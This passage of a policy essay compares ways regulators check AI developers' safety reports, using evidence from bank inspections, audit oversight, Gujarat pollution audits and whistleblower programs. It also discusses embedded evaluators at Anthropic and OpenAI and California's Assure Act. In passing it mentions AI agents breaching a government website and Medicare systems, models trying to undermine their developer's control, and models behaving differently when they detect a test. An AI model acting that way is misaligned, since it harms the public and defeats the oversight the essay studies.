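The two systems together found 38 incidents, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because an incident that is hard for one system to find is likely to be hard for the other. Even so, officials would learn much more from this estimate than from a count of reports.

Developers won't volunteer such figures if openness only brings them trouble, and the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI after the company had published many of its cases. Aviation regulators dealt with this problem decades ago. American pilots who report their own violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless they acted deliberately or caused an accident. An AI regulator could offer developers similar protection for incidents they find and report promptly, and reserve penalties for incidents they hide or make no serious effort to find.

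## What does checking beyond the documents add?

An official who reads a developer's reports learns only what the developer has noticed and decided to disclose. Officials can learn more by comparing those reports with the company's other statements, inspecting the company, relying on independent auditors or hearing from employees. Research on banks, accountants and polluting factories suggests that outside checks reveal a good deal that isn't in the documents, especially when a company can't refuse the inspection or choose its own auditor. AI developers in the United States can still refuse inspections and choose their own auditors, though a new California bill would change that.

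### Comparing a company's statements

Listed companies usually hold a conference call with investors when they announce their results. SEC staff sometimes quote these calls in their comment letters. In 2009, they asked LoJack, which sold tracking devices for stolen cars, why its annual report left out the loss of customers and revenue that its executives had mentioned on a call. LoJack promised to revise its future reports.

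Li, Rogo and colleagues (2023), in *The SEC’s Use of Voluntary Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure*, examined 14,562 exchanges about annual reports from 2004 to 2019. SEC staff cited an earnings call in 761 (5.2%) of them. The practice was rare at first, peaked at 11.6% in 2014, and never fell below 4% after that. Staff were more likely to cite a call when the annual report was gloomy or full of uncertain language, when they already had many questions, and when the company was in the news. They were less likely to cite one when they were busy.

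A call can also help staff challenge an evasive answer. The drinks company Brown-Forman told them in 2011 that it didn't prepare detailed accounts of how profitable each region was. Staff replied that an executive had discussed international sales growth on a call, and asked for the reports the executive had used to prepare for it.

About 61% of the companies promised to change their future filings, and 36% defended what they had written. But executives said less on later calls. Compared with calls at similar companies whose letters didn't mention a call, their calls became about 4% shorter, or roughly 250 words, and covered about one fewer topic out of 30. Applied Industrial Technologies told the SEC that it would stop discussing its 30 largest customer industries on calls. Investors lost a little information as a result, since the share of news that reached the market around a call fell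 by about 3%.

The study shows that having staff check calls takes few resources and gets companies to revise their filings, with a small loss of openness. It doesn't measure whether those staff catch more errors.

An official reviewing an AI developer could compare its safety reports with its share prospectus, its technical papers and interviews with its leaders. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came from comparing two of OpenAI's documents. Developers might react as the executives did and publish less, and they could withdraw more, because much of what they disclose about incidents is voluntary. Comparing statements also works only if the company has told the truth somewhere. If OpenAI's staff don't know that an agent has broken into a government website, the company's documents won't contradict each other about it.

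### Inspections that a company can't refuse

A bank that admits a borrower won't repay has to record a loss, so it has a reason to keep calling the loan healthy. Supervisors at the Bank of Italy receive regular reports from banks and also send inspectors to read the loan files. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2021), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, matched records of these inspections with data on individual loans across Italy. The banks didn't expect the inspections, and the choice among similar banks at a given time was close to random. The researchers could therefore compare inspected banks with similar ones that weren't inspected at the time.

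After an inspection, banks reclassified more of their loans as non-performing, meaning that the borrower was unlikely to repay in full. Supervisors already had the banks' reports, so the inspectors had apparently found losses that the reports concealed. Some of the reclassifications may have reflected honest disagreement, because whether a struggling company will repay is partly a matter of judgment. The banks also temporarily cut credit to weak companies and later lent more to productive ones, which is better evidence of changed conduct than most studies of SEC letters provide.

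Expecting an inspection can also improve people's work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse, inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. For years, some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't.

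The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive the coming year and more often reported serious flaws in its internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries whose governments block inspectors may differ in other ways that affect accounting, which could skew a simple comparison. But Lamoreaux found similar results when he compared how audits changed over time as the board gained access.

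China stopped blocking PCAOB inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the board couldn't inspect their auditors. The board then inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. In seven of the eight, it found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board tends to pick risky audits, so these eight may not be typical, and a poor audit doesn't prove that the accounts were wrong. But investors had relied on these firms for years and couldn't have detected the problem from their published opinions.

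Some facts about AI developers are likewise visible only to insiders or visitors. By comparing Anthropic's public report with a private version and internal data, METR learned that Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was close to the warning threshold. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Such outsiders also can't tell whether a developer's monitoring covers all of its internal models, since that depends on the company's procedures and not on the model.

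### Auditors that a company doesn't choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories have to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. Until 2009, every factory chose and paid its own auditor, and an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 factories, run with the state's pollution regulator.

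The regulator randomly selected some of the factories for a new system that differed from the old one in several ways:

- The regulator assigned the auditor at random, so the factory couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

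The technicians also measured pollution at factories under the old system, where auditors had reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The technicians found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the difference can't be due only to some firms being more competent or scrupulous. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate readings.

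The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the regulator introduced most of them together. A lawmaker who copied the random assignment but left out the repeated measurements might get a much weaker result. The factories had to meet a numerical limit that a technician could check with a meter, but AI safety has few such limits. The regulator could also close a factory, while California can only fine a developer under SB 53.

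Even so, a regulator could adapt most of the design. It could assign auditors to developers, pay them from a fund that all developers pay into, and have a second team repeat a random tenth of the safety tests on the same version of the model. Under Illinois's law, by contrast, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as in Gujarat's old system, and the auditor will presumably hope to keep the client.

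### Employees who report problems

Employees already know things that an inspector would have to discover. Dyck and colleagues credited employees with exposing 17% of the corporate frauds they studied. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered, the share was 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap suggests that rewards encourage people to come forward, although health care fraud may also be easier for employees to spot, and the sample contained few such cases.

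Two later studies used government records of employees' complaints about their companies' accounts. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing*, found that for at least two years after a complaint, companies were less likely to misreport than similar companies were. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, found that the authorities opened cases faster and won larger penalties when a whistleblower was involved. Employees may be more willing to report the clearest and most serious misconduct, which would explain part of the second result.

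Since 2011, the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion, giving them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. Officials have to sort through many tips to find the good ones. In fiscal year 2024, the agency received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers from punishment if they report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and brief their directors every quarter.

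But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

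The narrow definition may leave an engineer who trains models, and happens to see something alarming, only partly protected. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, so the engineer could safely report that the company had ignored its safety framework. That law probably wouldn't protect an engineer who reported a danger that involved no violation. Officials may need those reports most, because the American laws leave many dangerous choices legal.

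SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. Even if California paid them at the SEC's highest rate, a maximum fine would bring only $300,000, and an engineer at a leading developer could easily own shares worth more than that. Employees also can't report problems they haven't noticed. Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for weeks, so no whistleblower could have warned Australia in June.

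### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access to a developer's staff and internal data for weeks or months. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work on site at some banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same month.

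Anthropic acted first, announcing employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

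OpenAI followed a month later with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Each has a different task:

- **Apollo Research** is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.
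- **Goodfire**, which develops ways to read a model's internal activity, will help to monitor and debug training.

The table compares the terms for three of the teams.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
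| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for sensitive material | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Remarks by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, though both use the developer's models or computing power for free. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. According to the dates in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team finished an earlier assessment at Anthropic on October 29 and published it a week later.

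Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions. That is a safeguard, but the right to redact can be almost as powerful as the right to block. For the assessment METR published in November, most of which predates the October announcement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It removed most of the key evidence, though METR had the right to say so.

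OpenAI's assessors negotiated similar rights to explain what they couldn't do. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, such as the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a summary of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

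The restriction on Transluce may be the most serious. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only about released models. OpenAI's most capable model may well be unreleased, and the public knows least about unreleased models. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the agreement doesn't promise them to a regulator.

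Several researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly is unlikely to use that route. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

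Transluce itself wrote that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo had said OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Mowshowitz also doubts that Altman has kept his word, but points out that OpenAI chose credible assessors when it didn't have to choose any. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

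Both companies could end these arrangements whenever they became inconvenient. The Italian banks and the Gujarat factories had no such option.

### California's Assure Act

On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would require large frontier developers to have embedded evaluators assigned by the state (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). State assignment is the feature of Gujarat's system that Illinois left out.

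The bill would also change several of the rules in SB 53:

| | SB 53 | Assure Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers count as large | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Time to report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Risk assessment before internal use | Not required | Required |
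| Emergency orders by the state | No | Yes |

The new definition of a large developer would include a well-funded startup that trains powerful models but sells very little. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. It would also cover the kinds of incident that occurred in summer 2026 and strengthen protections for whistleblowers. The Office of Emergency Services could issue an emergency order requiring a developer to contain an incident or disclose information about it, powers it lacks under SB 53.

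Lawmakers may weaken the bill before they vote on it, as they did with SB 53 when they dropped its yearly audits. A new governor would also have to sign it. If it becomes law, its effect will depend on details such as who pays the evaluators and whether state officials can read their unredacted findings. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the state should control the evaluators' pay as well as their assignments, and should have someone else repeat part of the evaluators' work.

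### Objections to embedded evaluators

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't be a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with equally close ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

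The argument about authority is hard to answer, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't make them leave. Evidence from the SEC supports the argument about closeness, since its accountants caught about half as many known errors when their former firm had audited the company. But METR's ties to Anthropic didn't stop it from publicly disagreeing with the company about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed the warning threshold. A law that gave evaluators a right of access would remove their main reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and the government could move them between companies every few years.

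Developers have reason to worry that outside evaluators will expose their secrets. An evaluator who works with two companies could accidentally reveal one's secrets to the other, and attackers might find it easier to steal secrets from the evaluator than from the developer. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

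Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, as they do at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names for them (METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026)). These precautions make it harder for colleagues to check each other's work.

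Checking beyond the documents costs little by the industry's standards. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the nonprofit METR sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. A developer with revenue of $32.6 billion a year takes in that much in about 80 minutes. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. The developer's staff also have to spend time answering questions, and a delayed release could cost far more than the evaluators do.

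A shortage of qualified people is a more serious obstacle than money. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI and also advises the EU's AI Office, which supervises both companies. METR lists 27 technical staff, so the six at Anthropic would be more than a fifth of them. Giving ten developers a team of six each would take 60 people who understand frontier models and don't work for a company that builds them. That is a fifth of the number who review filings at the SEC, but few people have the skills, and the developers can pay them much more.

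In September 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. One sets criteria for recognizing independent organizations that assess AI systems (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). The other creates a register of auditors by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered people can't carry out the audits it covers. The register can keep out unqualified people, but it won't train new auditors. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that a separate Californian system would clash with national and international standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

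Access doesn't guarantee a good assessment. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could still mislead an evaluator who has full access.

### What the documents are still for

Inspectors can't check everything, and inspections work better when officials have some idea where to look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat. The regulator more than doubled how often it inspected a randomly chosen group of factories, but their average pollution did not fall significantly. The extra visits did not make the regulator more likely to find the extreme polluters, because officials had already been visiting the factories they suspected. The researchers estimated that inspections reduced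 pollution about three times as much when officials chose the targets as when they inspected the same number of factories at random.

Reading a developer's documents can help an inspector decide which claims to suspect. Suppose a developer makes 50 checkable claims about safety in a year, five of them are false, and an inspector has time to investigate five. An inspector who picks at random will find 0.5 false claims on average. But suppose a reviewer first reads all the documents and marks 15 claims as doubtful because they are vague, inconsistent or much more favorable than competitors' claims. If four of the false claims are among those 15, an inspector who picks five from that list at random will find about 1.3 on average (5 × 4/15). It would still be wise to choose some claims at random from the full set, since developers will learn what makes a reviewer suspicious.

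A published document also commits the developer to a statement that an inspector can test. The main claim the judge let the SEC pursue against SolarWinds rested on both specific security statements on the company's website and internal documents that seemed to contradict them. Similarly, METR could challenge Anthropic's August report because Anthropic had made a specific claim, "not yet by a factor of 2". If the company had written only that AI "may accelerate" its research, METR would still have found the private estimate but would have had no specific claim to compare it with.
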